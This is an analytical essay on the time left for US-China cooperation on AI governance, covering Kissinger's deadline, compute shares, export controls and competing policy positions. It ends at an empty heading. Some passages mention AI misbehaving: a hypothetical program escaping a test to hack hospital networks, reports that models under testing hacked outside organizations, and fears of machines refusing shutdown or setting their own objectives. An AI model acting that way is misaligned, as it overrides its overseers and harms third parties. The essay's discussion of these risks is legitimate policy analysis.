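# How Long the United States and China Have to Cooperate on AI Governance, and What Could End the Chance

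## Where the claim of five to ten years comes from, and what it says

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence, and since 2023 people in both countries have debated whether their governments can agree on rules for it. Some who want an agreement say there is little time to reach one. An early and often repeated figure, five to ten years, comes from an interview with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who arranged the American opening to China in the early 1970s. He talked with journalists from The Economist for more than eight hours over two days in late April 2023, a few weeks before he turned 100. The magazine published the interview on May 17 and released a lightly edited transcript, *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023).

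The magazine's own article summarized Kissinger's view as a claim that fast progress in AI leaves America and China only five to ten years to find a way to get along, but he never says this in the transcript. Near the end of the first day, the interviewer asked how much time remained. Kissinger answered "probably not enough to give a perfect answer" and added that the technology would become "more and more dangerous when combined with the other factors, within five years." Some minutes later, the interviewer said that "five to 10 years was the horizon" they had been discussing, and counted forward to 2028 to ask whether the next American president would be up to the job. Kissinger responded to the part about presidents and did not object to the number. He did once mention "the next 10 years" himself, while wondering whether leaders in America, Europe, China and India could rise to the task.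 So Kissinger himself gave the five-year warning, but the deadline of five to ten years is in the journalists' words. He may well have given that range in a part of the conversation that the magazine left out, since the transcript is much too short to cover all eight hours.

His subject was wider than AI. He kept returning to whether the two countries could "coexist without the threat of all-out war with each other," and he compared their position to Europe's before 1914, when neither side had much room to concede. Taiwan was his main worry, and AI was the reason for urgency. In the past, he said, distance and poor aim had kept any state from destroying all its opponents, but those limits were disappearing: "Every adversary is 100 percent vulnerable." Weapons could now pick out their own targets, and the rule that a human must always be in the chain of command might not hold in practice.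 He also thought that machines might come to refuse to be switched off, though here he deferred to scientists who "know more than I do." The number of years is a veteran diplomat's judgment of how long a dangerous rivalry can go on unmanaged while the weapons improve. He does not derive it in the transcript from a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a certain date.

He proposed a modest remedy. The two presidents would tell each other that their countries were the greatest dangers to peace. Each would name a small group of advisers with quick access to the other side's group, and the presidents would meet once or twice a year to review the results. Both would tone down their rhetoric on Taiwan without announcing it. On technology, he wanted "baby steps towards arms control," in which each side showed the other some material about its new capabilities. He knew from experience that even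 this could go badly. When he began describing weapons at a negotiation with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, he recalled, the Soviet minister of production made such a scene that his own side took him out of the room, and he made another when they brought him back.

Several retellings kept this meaning. The British daily Morning Star wrote that the two countries had five to ten years to come to terms, because of AI and its military uses. Re: Russia's *Realpolitik's creed* (2023) gave the same period for settling relations by diplomacy, after which events could become irreversible. Others turned the deadline into a prediction of war. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Kissinger* put a third world war "Within 5 Years," and the first paragraph put it within five to ten. The article explained only later that this was the time available for avoiding one. In South Korea, Lee (2023), in *South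 Korea deflects on US-China conflict*, opened with a warning of possible fighting over Taiwan in the next five to ten years and gave the milder version three paragraphs later. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China are in a 'classic pre-World*, reported the remarks on AI and war for Fortune without a time limit. Kissinger himself was less certain than the headlines suggested. A month later, The Star's *Kissinger sees war over Taiwan likely unless US China back down* (2023) quoted him as still undecided about how the tension would end, since the two governments had not yet tried the kind of dialogue he had in mind.

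If 2033 passes without a war, the claim will have been wrong as a prediction, but it could still have been right as a deadline, because the chance to settle matters may have passed unnoticed, with the consequences yet to come.

Counted from publication, five to ten years runs from May 2028 to May 2033. As of early December 2026, the near end is about seventeen months away, within Donald Trump's current term, and the far end is almost six and a half years away. Kissinger later narrowed the subject to AI in an October 2023 essay with the political scientist Graham Allison and in *Genesis*, a book he wrote with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie and finished shortly before his death that November. *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025), a review of the book, says it allows a decade "at most" to get things right. That would move the far end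 by no more than a year.

### What would have to be agreed, and what would count as too late

"Find a way to get along" is too vague to test against events. Here, "window" means the period in which the two governments can still reach an agreement, put it into effect and have it be useful. How long the window stays open depends on how much they try to agree on. Their options fall into four levels of cooperation, from easiest to hardest.

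| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Officials meet on a schedule to discuss AI | Kissinger's two groups of advisers, reporting to presidents who meet every year |
| Incident channel | One government warns the other directly of a serious AI accident or attack | Washington tells Beijing that an American AI program has escaped a test and is breaking into Chinese hospital networks |
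| Shared testing standards | Developers in both countries run the same safety tests | Before release, every developer checks whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus |
| Verified limits | Both sides accept binding restrictions and can check that the other observes them | A ceiling on the computing power for training one model, which inspectors confirm at data centers |

Most of what Kissinger proposed in 2023 belongs to the first level, though he tentatively reached toward the higher ones. His five to ten years does not look hard to meet as a deadline for starting regular talks, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold them, under what Washington calls the SI Dialogue. It is far more demanding as a deadline for arms control. *Genesis* goes to the top of the scale. It proposes a body above governments that would license the facilities where AI is made,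 and a joint American-Chinese protocol for managing the dangers. Reiss asks how the licensing body would ensure compliance or punish violators, a question that applies to any limit worth having. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human must always be in the nuclear chain of command. That agreement limits the use of AI, but it falls short of the fourth level because it includes no means of checking compliance.

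People who say the window is closing can mean that an agreement will become impossible, that it will come too late to matter, or that nobody will be able to enforce it.

Kissinger gave an example of the first, in which terms existed but were no longer politically possible. In 1916, he said, British, German and French officials in talks with one another agreed on peace without victory, but did not know how to tell their peoples after a million casualties. The offensives at Verdun and the Somme went ahead and killed, by his count, close to two million more. The United States and China may gladly sign an agreement that comes too late, after the harm is done or the technology they meant to restrain has spread. An unenforceable agreement may be signed in time and still fail because one side can break it without the other noticing.

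A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) calls it a critical input to developing, training and deploying AI. The amounts are large enough to be conspicuous. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips worth about $7 billion and drew as much power as 250,000 households. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download, run and alter. Neither the developer nor a government can recall such a model once it is released.

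The three ways the chance to cooperate could end affect the four levels of cooperation very differently. Regular talks seldom become impossible for good, because governments can resume talks they have broken off, and bad relations are a reason to hold them. An incident channel becomes more useful as AI grows more capable, until an attack can do its damage faster than one government can contact the other. Shared testing standards come too late for any dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but they may still help catch the next one.

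Verified limits need the most political trust, depend on inspectors being able to find the relevant computers, and have to keep up with the hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, if a limit took two years to negotiate, the leading machines would be about six times as powerful at the end of the talks as at the start. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the window for verified limits will close before 2030 and that the window for an incident channel will stay open indefinitely.

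Many arguments tie the closing of the window to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In 2023, Bove described it as technology that can match human capabilities and reasoning and that might be only a few years away. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date for it means little without the definition used. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far beyond human ability, but since 2026 the Trump administration has used the word, shortened to SI, as another name for AI. The SI Dialogue is therefore a set of talks about the risks and benefits of AI in general, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

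### Why these two countries

An agreement between the United States and China can do much about AI only if most of the relevant AI is developed in those two countries. By number of models, it largely is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third.

The United States and China are commonly said to hold about 90% of the world's compute. That figure most probably comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, the United States had 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China had 15%. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but they think the shares are broadly representative. They also count by location, so a computer in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is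 counted as Malaysian. The Federal Reserve (2026), which made its own comparison using data from the research institute Epoch AI, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

A second possible origin is a count by Oxford researchers that the NZ Herald reported. American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs, almost two-thirds of the total, and Chinese companies ran 39, giving the two countries a joint share of about 95%. This is weak evidence for the same claim because the count doesn't measure the size of the hubs. The researchers also looked at only nine cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, so a high joint share was more or less built into the sample.

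Newer data give a lower figure than 90%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026, using customs records and estimates of domestic production, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, for a total of about 82%. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the world is catching up. China's share is also the hardest to measure. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

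Smuggling on this scale exists because of export controls, the American rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. The restrictions on renting have had wide gaps. Epoch AI noted that in the spring of 2026 Chinese customers could generally still use chips housed in other countries, subject to sanctions screening and limits on the end use. The controls contribute to the American lead and are a standing Chinese grievance, so nearly every proposal for a deal involves them.

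For an agreement about frontier models, the two countries' share of the compute used to train those models matters more than their share of all chips. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, most recently in August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover almost everyone now able to train a frontier model. It is less clear whether that would last, since about 18% of recent compute is in other countries, and Reiss doubts that those countries would accept a subordinate position forever.

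Some people think the two governments have fewer than ten years to reach an agreement, others think the United States should secure a larger lead before it makes a deal, and others think there is no fixed deadline. They disagree on five points: how soon AI could make it too late for an agreement, how the capability gap (the months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones) affects each side's willingness to agree, whether anyone could verify a deal, how long the diplomacy takes, and which political events could end or revive the talks.

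## The case that fewer than ten years remain

People who expect the chance to cooperate to end within ten years disagree about what will end it. Some think AI is advancing faster than diplomats can negotiate. Others worry that too many companies will soon be building and selling powerful models for any rule to work, or that armed forces will come to depend on AI and refuse to give it up. But they all make much the same argument, that an agreement would help both countries, that some change already under way will make it impossible, useless or unenforceable, and that negotiating takes so long that the governments have to begin well before the change is complete. Any date has to be based on the second claim, and most of these writers are vaguest about that one.

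### AI moves faster than diplomats

Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) made the argument about speed in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in *Foreign Affairs* five months after the Economist interview. They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. This gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous uses. They thought a deal was possible in principle because the United States and the Soviet Union had found "islands of shared interests" while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

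They were less hopeful about the time available because they saw important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments had developed the bomb, but private companies were leading in AI and would probably give national interests too little weight. AI was hard to observe, unlike warheads, which inspectors could count. It was also "advancing and spreading at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible." Arms control had taken decades, but restraints on AI would have to come before each society built it into its security structure, "that is, before machines begin to set their own objectives," which some experts thought likely within five years.

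Five years from October 2023 is October 2028, close to the near end of the range in the interview. The figure is weaker than it looks because Kissinger and Allison did not name the experts or explain their reasoning. Their sentence also treats heavy military dependence on AI and the development of AI that sets its own goals as one event, though either can happen without the other. An army can depend heavily on AI that only recognizes targets, for example. The five years apply only to machines that set their own goals. The 2028 date makes more sense as a deadline for the first restraints than for everything the two men wanted, since they left a global order for AI to "the longer run."

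In *The National Insecurity of AI*, written after a 2024 workshop of former officials and business leaders, Allison concluded that "no one knows how likely these risks are" or what to do about them. He was more certain that AI was advancing quickly, and thought its pace made the seven years the United States took to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb seem slow.

The best evidence that diplomacy is slow comes from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls the negotiation behind the November 2024 statement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few reasonable people would dispute that statement, yet it took more than a year to agree on. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international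 bodies, so agreeing would visibly set Beijing apart from Moscow. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" (CNAS, 2026). If an uncontroversial statement with no inspections takes a year, limits that require verification will presumably take several. But one slow negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule, and a frightening accident could speed up the next one.

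Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western governments often think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more commonly want trust before they cooperate. Bad relations therefore give Chinese officials a reason to wait, which might slow talks. She thinks AI may be weakening this habit of waiting for trust, because an accident in one country can harm the other whether or not they trust each other.

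Relations may also be getting worse while the technology improves. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described an exponential curve of innovation "rising steeply" while the line for relations between the two countries fell, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress.

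Sullivan concludes that engagement cannot wait, but he gives no year. It would be hard to name one, since he leaves open whether AI is a "normal" technology that will take decades to adopt fully or an explosion of superintelligence is only a few years away. The speed of AI implies a deadline only if one accepts a forecast of when AI will become too dangerous or too powerful for an agreement to help.

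The two governments could also try to moderate the pace of AI development. Before the talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged them to discuss ways of doing so in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked outside organizations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to back international efforts to pace development. The think tank argued that researchers trying to keep AI under control lack time more than chips, energy or money, and that the governments should explore pacing before "it is too late."

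If this is right, the time left is not fixed, because a modest early deal to slow development would leave more time for an ambitious one. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's choice to lead its delegation, had rejected the idea two days before the think tank published its proposal: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the presidents' Washington summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident channel beforehand.

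### Ferguson's case for détente while China is behind

The historian Niall Ferguson fears an earlier danger, a war that starts because one side is ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), which Stanford's Hoover Institution published in June, calls for "a rapid transition to a new détente based on AI arms control." His argument is based on Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic made available to selected organizations in April 2026. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, and combined several flaws in Linux to take full control of a machine. Ferguson reasons that for at least six months the United States would have such a weapon and China would not.

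Ferguson compares this period to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Unless Xi Jinping trusts the Americans to restrain themselves, he has a reason to act before they launch a cyberattack. His most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. He might not need to invade, because China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. Ferguson thinks the crisis is much closer than many experts assume. They expect Xi to wait for Taiwan's next election, in January 2028, in the hope of winning the island politically.

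Ferguson thinks that China "needs to discuss arms limitation now precisely because it is behind," whereas Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up. He also thinks the United States needs a deal. It has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024, and he doubts that it can afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, just as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb from the late 1960s.

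January 2028 is the earliest date that any of these authors discusses, but Ferguson links it to a crisis over Taiwan and sets no deadline for an agreement. Such a crisis would not necessarily end the chance to cooperate. In Ferguson's account of the Cold War, the superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962 and limited their arsenals afterward.

His proposal has an unstated deadline. He cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including foreign and open-source ones, would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Counting from April 2026, that means between October 2026 and October 2027, after which a ban on spreading models of that level would come too late. The earlier date was plausible, because in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026) describes the shock in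 Silicon Valley at how close it came to the American frontier. The two governments could still try to stop the spread of stronger models, but they would face the same short deadline each time.

Ferguson's reading of the nuclear precedent is also open to dispute. *Before parity*, an essay China Books Review published the month before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that no credible conversation about controlling AI will be possible until China has comparable capabilities. Yet it also says the United States has only "a narrow window to shape norms" before China catches up. Both claims can be true if the two countries can agree on principles now but on limits only once their capabilities are comparable. In that case, a verified deal would have to wait until then, even if the delay were dangerous.

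### A rule is easier to enforce on two dozen laboratories

Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, is concerned more with how many organizations a rule would have to bind than with what AI can do. His essay, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), was a runner-up in the annual contest of China Focus, a blog at the University of California San Diego. He begins with the failure of the tariffs and export controls that American governments of both parties used for a decade to pull companies out of China. Most companies rerouted their business instead of leaving. In 2019, some 50,000 exporters supplied the Chinese goods that Washington was trying to control. By contrast, he estimates that about two dozen organizations in the two countries, most of them close to the state, own the most advanced AI models and the chips that train them. Governments can summon these organizations'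 chief executives by name.

Andrade explains why the trade measures failed using the work of William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft (the use of economic means for political ends). Norris holds that a state can pressure another effectively only under three conditions. Andrade argues that tariffs and export controls met none of them, and then adapts each condition to cooperation on AI.

| Norris's condition | Why the trade measures failed | What Andrade proposes for AI |
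|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry: the state applying pressure needs the trade less than its target does | Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China could cut off rare earths in return | An incident channel for AI in command systems, which both sides want because an accident would endanger both |
| Inelasticity: the target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price | From 2017 to 2024 China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan | Common tests for dangerous capabilities, which no company can avoid by shipping through a third country |
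| Proportionality: the demand is small enough for the target to accept | Beijing would have had to accept American dominance of advanced technology indefinitely | A ban on AI that modifies itself without human approval, helps design weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyberattacks on its own |

Andrade sees signs that the advantage is already shrinking. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude models after the company insisted on conditions for their military use, so governments and laboratories no longer reliably want the same things. Chinese laboratories sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and neither government can easily monitor people who run open-weight models privately. "A rule negotiated now will bind," he writes, "whereas in five years, it may not." On his timeline, the window closes in about 2031 because a later agreement might be unenforceable.

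Among these authors, only Andrade gives his own estimate, in years, of how long a rule will hold, but he doesn't show how he reached five years. He gives no growth rate for laboratories or foreign sales that would support that figure, and he names only nine of the two dozen organizations. His adaptation of Norris is also loose in places. A company can't use shipping to get around a common test, but it can skip the test or cheat on it, so verification is still a problem.

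How quickly the number of laboratories covered by a rule grows depends on the rule. The most powerful models of any given year may keep coming from a few companies, since the machines that train them cost billions of dollars. A rule that covered only those models might be as easy to apply in 2031 as it is now. But Andrade's example is an audit of every training run above a certain amount of compute. As chips get cheaper, more developers exceed any fixed amount each year, and a rule about models that could help make a biological weapon would likewise cover more developers over time. His argument therefore applies better to rules about a fixed level of danger than to rules about whichever models are most advanced at the time.

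He also notes that political hostility has kept American and Chinese laboratories from setting up in each other's markets. The kind of subsidiaries and joint ventures that helped defeat the tariffs may therefore never form between them, which counts against his own deadline. The networks that do grow will run through other countries, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not directly bind the companies and customers there.

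### Armed forces may not give AI up

An army that gives up AI while its rival keeps it will expect to be slower and weaker in the next war. Anyone who wants limits on military AI therefore has a reason to agree on them before commanders rely on it. Kissinger and Allison had this in mind when they wrote about each society's security structure, and several Chinese scholars discussed the subject in 2026.

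*Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao Junyong, 2026) appeared in the state-run magazine Beijing Review days after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xiao, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, warns that AI is moving into autonomous weapons, unmanned craft and nuclear decision-making, and that operators might have too little time to intervene if such a system escalated a conflict. He wants the two governments to ban combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems and to set up channels for managing the risks of unmanned craft. He uses the phrase "narrowing window" only in a heading and gives no date. He also does not claim that armed forces would be unable to remove AI later.

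Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that neither government is willing or likely to make concessions voluntarily on military AI. Each new deployment presses the other side to match it, and the two may "win the race but lose security." Armed forces also often adopt a technology before anyone has written rules for it, Qi notes. At the strategic level, commanders and machines share the work at many points in a large system, so negotiators would have trouble defining what a ban covered, and inspectors would have no single device to remove.

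Kissinger and Allison's examples show that states sometimes give up weapons they already have. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range nuclear forces. Qi's description suggests that AI would be harder to give up than missiles, which are separate objects that a state can destroy while leaving the rest of its forces intact. Some limits on AI may still be possible even though removing it would be difficult.

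Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao Qian's at the Tsinghua center, takes a middle position in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and says both countries should also consider AI's benefits there. He wants them to break these systems down into steps, assess the risk at each step, and find red lines both can accept. If he is right, a total ban is already out of reach, but the two governments can still forbid particular uses.

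None of these scholars sets a deadline. The only future year Qi names is 2035, China's target for basically modernizing its armed forces. Treating that year as the deadline would assume that limits remain possible until the modernization is complete, but armies may depend on AI long before then. That process is well under way in the American forces. Ferguson quotes a Financial Times report that more than 20,000 people in 35 military organizations were using Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for handling battlefield data, by May 2025. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an "AI-first" force.

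A worldwide treaty is unlikely to arrive soon enough to change this. Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told an audience at Tsinghua in July 2026 that "machine warfare is coming." He thinks a major global convention remains unlikely in the short term and that governments should turn to pragmatic dialogue (Yang, *'Machine warfare is coming'*).

Military adoption may make limits on AI harder to agree on, but it makes a channel for discussing incidents more useful. Qi proposes one that would initially be used only to establish whether an apparent AI failure is real, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. Officials would exchange a short list of facts, such as when the incident began, which sector it affected and how confident they were about its source. The channel would be worth having even after both militaries depend on AI.

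### Urgency without a date

Most people who call for haste don't say how much time they think remains. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), for example, Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes that longer delay means greater risk and less chance of containing it, and that "the time to act is now." Xiao Qian, writing in September 2026, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI, and said they "need to move quickly." *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group known for its warnings about superintelligence, collects similar Chinese statements. In one, the scientist Zeng Yi says that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, which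 is a strong reason to want an agreement but doesn't show how soon one is needed.

Claims like these are hard to prove wrong, and people have been making them for some time. In early 2024, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote in The Diplomat that the meetings due over the following year offered "a critical window of opportunity" (*To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*). The two governments held one round of official talks in Geneva and later agreed on the sentence on nuclear weapons, after which the official talks lapsed. In 2026 other authors were still describing an open window. Perhaps 2024 was never critical, or perhaps the governments lost a good chance that year and nobody can yet tell. Readers who have seen several such claims can reasonably ask for an estimate in years.

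The best reply is that governments have reason to hurry even if nobody knows the date. Sullivan argues similarly that a government should prepare for every scenario, from slow adoption to sudden superintelligence. Suppose that a useful agreement takes three years, from the first serious talks to working inspections, and that the window is equally likely to close in any of the next ten years. If the governments begin at once, they have a 70% chance of finishing in time. Each year of delay lowers that chance by ten percentage points, so waiting two years reduces it to 50%.

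How much a delay matters, however, depends on the assumption that the window will close within ten years. If it is equally likely to close in any of the next fifty, the two chances become 94% and 90%, and each year of delay lowers the chance by only two points. That may be reason enough not to delay regular talks or an incident channel, since neither requires much of either country. Verified limits would require a great deal, and a government deciding how much to concede for them needs at least a rough idea of when the window will close. Uncertainty can justify an early start, but showing that fewer than ten years remain requires a forecast of AI or of politics.

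*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a conditional treaty. The two governments would agree on it now, but it would restrict AI development only when a serious threat, such as losing control of AI, came too close. The article describes this as "solving the timing problem," because the treaty would work whether AGI arrived in two years or ten. Governments could put off the restrictions until they need them. But they would still have to agree on what counts as too close, and on who would check, before the danger arrived, and they don't know when that will be.

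## The case for securing an American lead before making a deal

Some American officials and analysts think an early deal would be bad. They believe waiting favors the United States if it uses the time to extend its lead, because if China lost hope of catching up, it would accept and keep terms that it would now reject or break.

### Talk about safety now, negotiate limits later

Chris McGuire sets out a plan along these lines in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. McGuire led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wants an agreement eventually, because a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could do catastrophic harm to both countries, and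 he thinks dealing with such dangers will require China's help in the long run. But he believes Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists. He puts China eight months behind the United States, close enough for Beijing to think it can catch up, and he expects it to refuse any limit that would make that harder.

McGuire's main evidence is the first official round of talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The American side sent technical experts to describe the most serious shared risks, and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) largely agrees about who came and what they wanted, but adds that the two sides had expected different conversations, which is a milder explanation than bad faith. One meeting isn't enough to show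 which explanation is right.

McGuire also points out that leading People's Liberation Army strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He says China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, though he gives no examples. He expects the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to remain the only one of its kind, because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would give up. Trump and Xi have since gone a little further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. But that barely limits either army, because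 each can keep a human involved and still use AI for almost everything else.

For now, McGuire would limit talks between the two governments to safety. The United States would refuse to discuss export controls while tightening them in a campaign of "maximum pressure." He wants to stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries, or using American technology to make their own.

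He is less specific about the limits he would seek afterward. They would most likely cover the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, which he says both countries have an interest in preventing. He expects a serious agreement to put "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, but he does not propose a ceiling on compute or a particular test.

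McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat to their security and would negotiate to get even modest limits on it. They would also be more likely to keep the agreement, because they would expect the United States to use its better models to catch them cheating.

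The point about cheating is the least developed. McGuire writes that any agreement today "would be impossible to verify," but he doesn't explain how better models would reveal what the United States cannot see now. In his history, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nine months later they had a hotline and a partial test ban. That account suggests that a shared fright produced the agreements, and he names no case in which widening a lead did. He rejects waiting for an AI version of the crisis as a gamble on a disaster, and loosening the controls as a gamble on Chinese goodwill. Those are good reasons to dislike the alternatives, but they don't show that pressure would work.

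McGuire's numbers imply a minimum time for the pressure to work, though he does not say how long it would take. If American progress is steady, the lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops entirely. Extending the lead from eight months to 18 or 24 would then take ten to 16 months. If the controls instead cut Chinese progress to half the American pace, it would take 20 to 32 months. Washington tightened the controls in mid-November 2026, so at that rate the lead would reach 18 months in July 2028 and 24 months in July 2029, after Trump's term has ended. Serious negotiations would begin only then, after the first five of Kissinger's five to ten years had passed.

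### The administration values the lead for its own sake

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race." Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts this with the Biden administration, which saw AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win. An agreement is worth more to the leader if neither side can win, because the leader then has to live with its rival indefinitely and has reason to manage common dangers. If one side can win outright, a rule that slows the leader may cause it to lose the race.

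The same outlook made the administration more willing than McGuire to let Chinese customers use American technology. Werbach quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who wants to maximize the use of American models on American hardware "all over the world." By November 2026 the administration had moved closer to McGuire's position, with new restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

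One of Bessent's two reasons for staying ahead is bargaining power. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he said during the Beijing summit in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese would talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead." This claim is hard to test, since China has been behind each time the two governments have held such talks. If McGuire is right that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue to get technology, its willingness to talk is weak evidence that it would accept limits.

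Bessent's other reason is defense. After the November summit in Shenzhen, he called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers, AsiaOne reported. He had already told the Economic Club that China getting ahead was the biggest risk of AI. Seth (2026) noted in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that this ranked it above both safety and job losses.

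Trump has mostly argued against new rules. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his White House summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Justice Department can prosecute an American company, but it has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that Bessent was proposing an incident channel to China that same week. Trump accepted the channel but resisted further guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

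In November he softened slightly. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi he thought minimum guardrails were a good idea, though the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

None of these statements specifies how large a lead the United States would need before it started accepting limits. McGuire wants the lead in order to get a deal, while Trump and Bessent want it whether or not a deal follows. The further ahead the country gets, the more it has to lose by slowing down. McGuire's plan therefore depends on a later American government restraining itself when its lead is largest, and on China believing that it will.

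### Skeptics who want no deal at all

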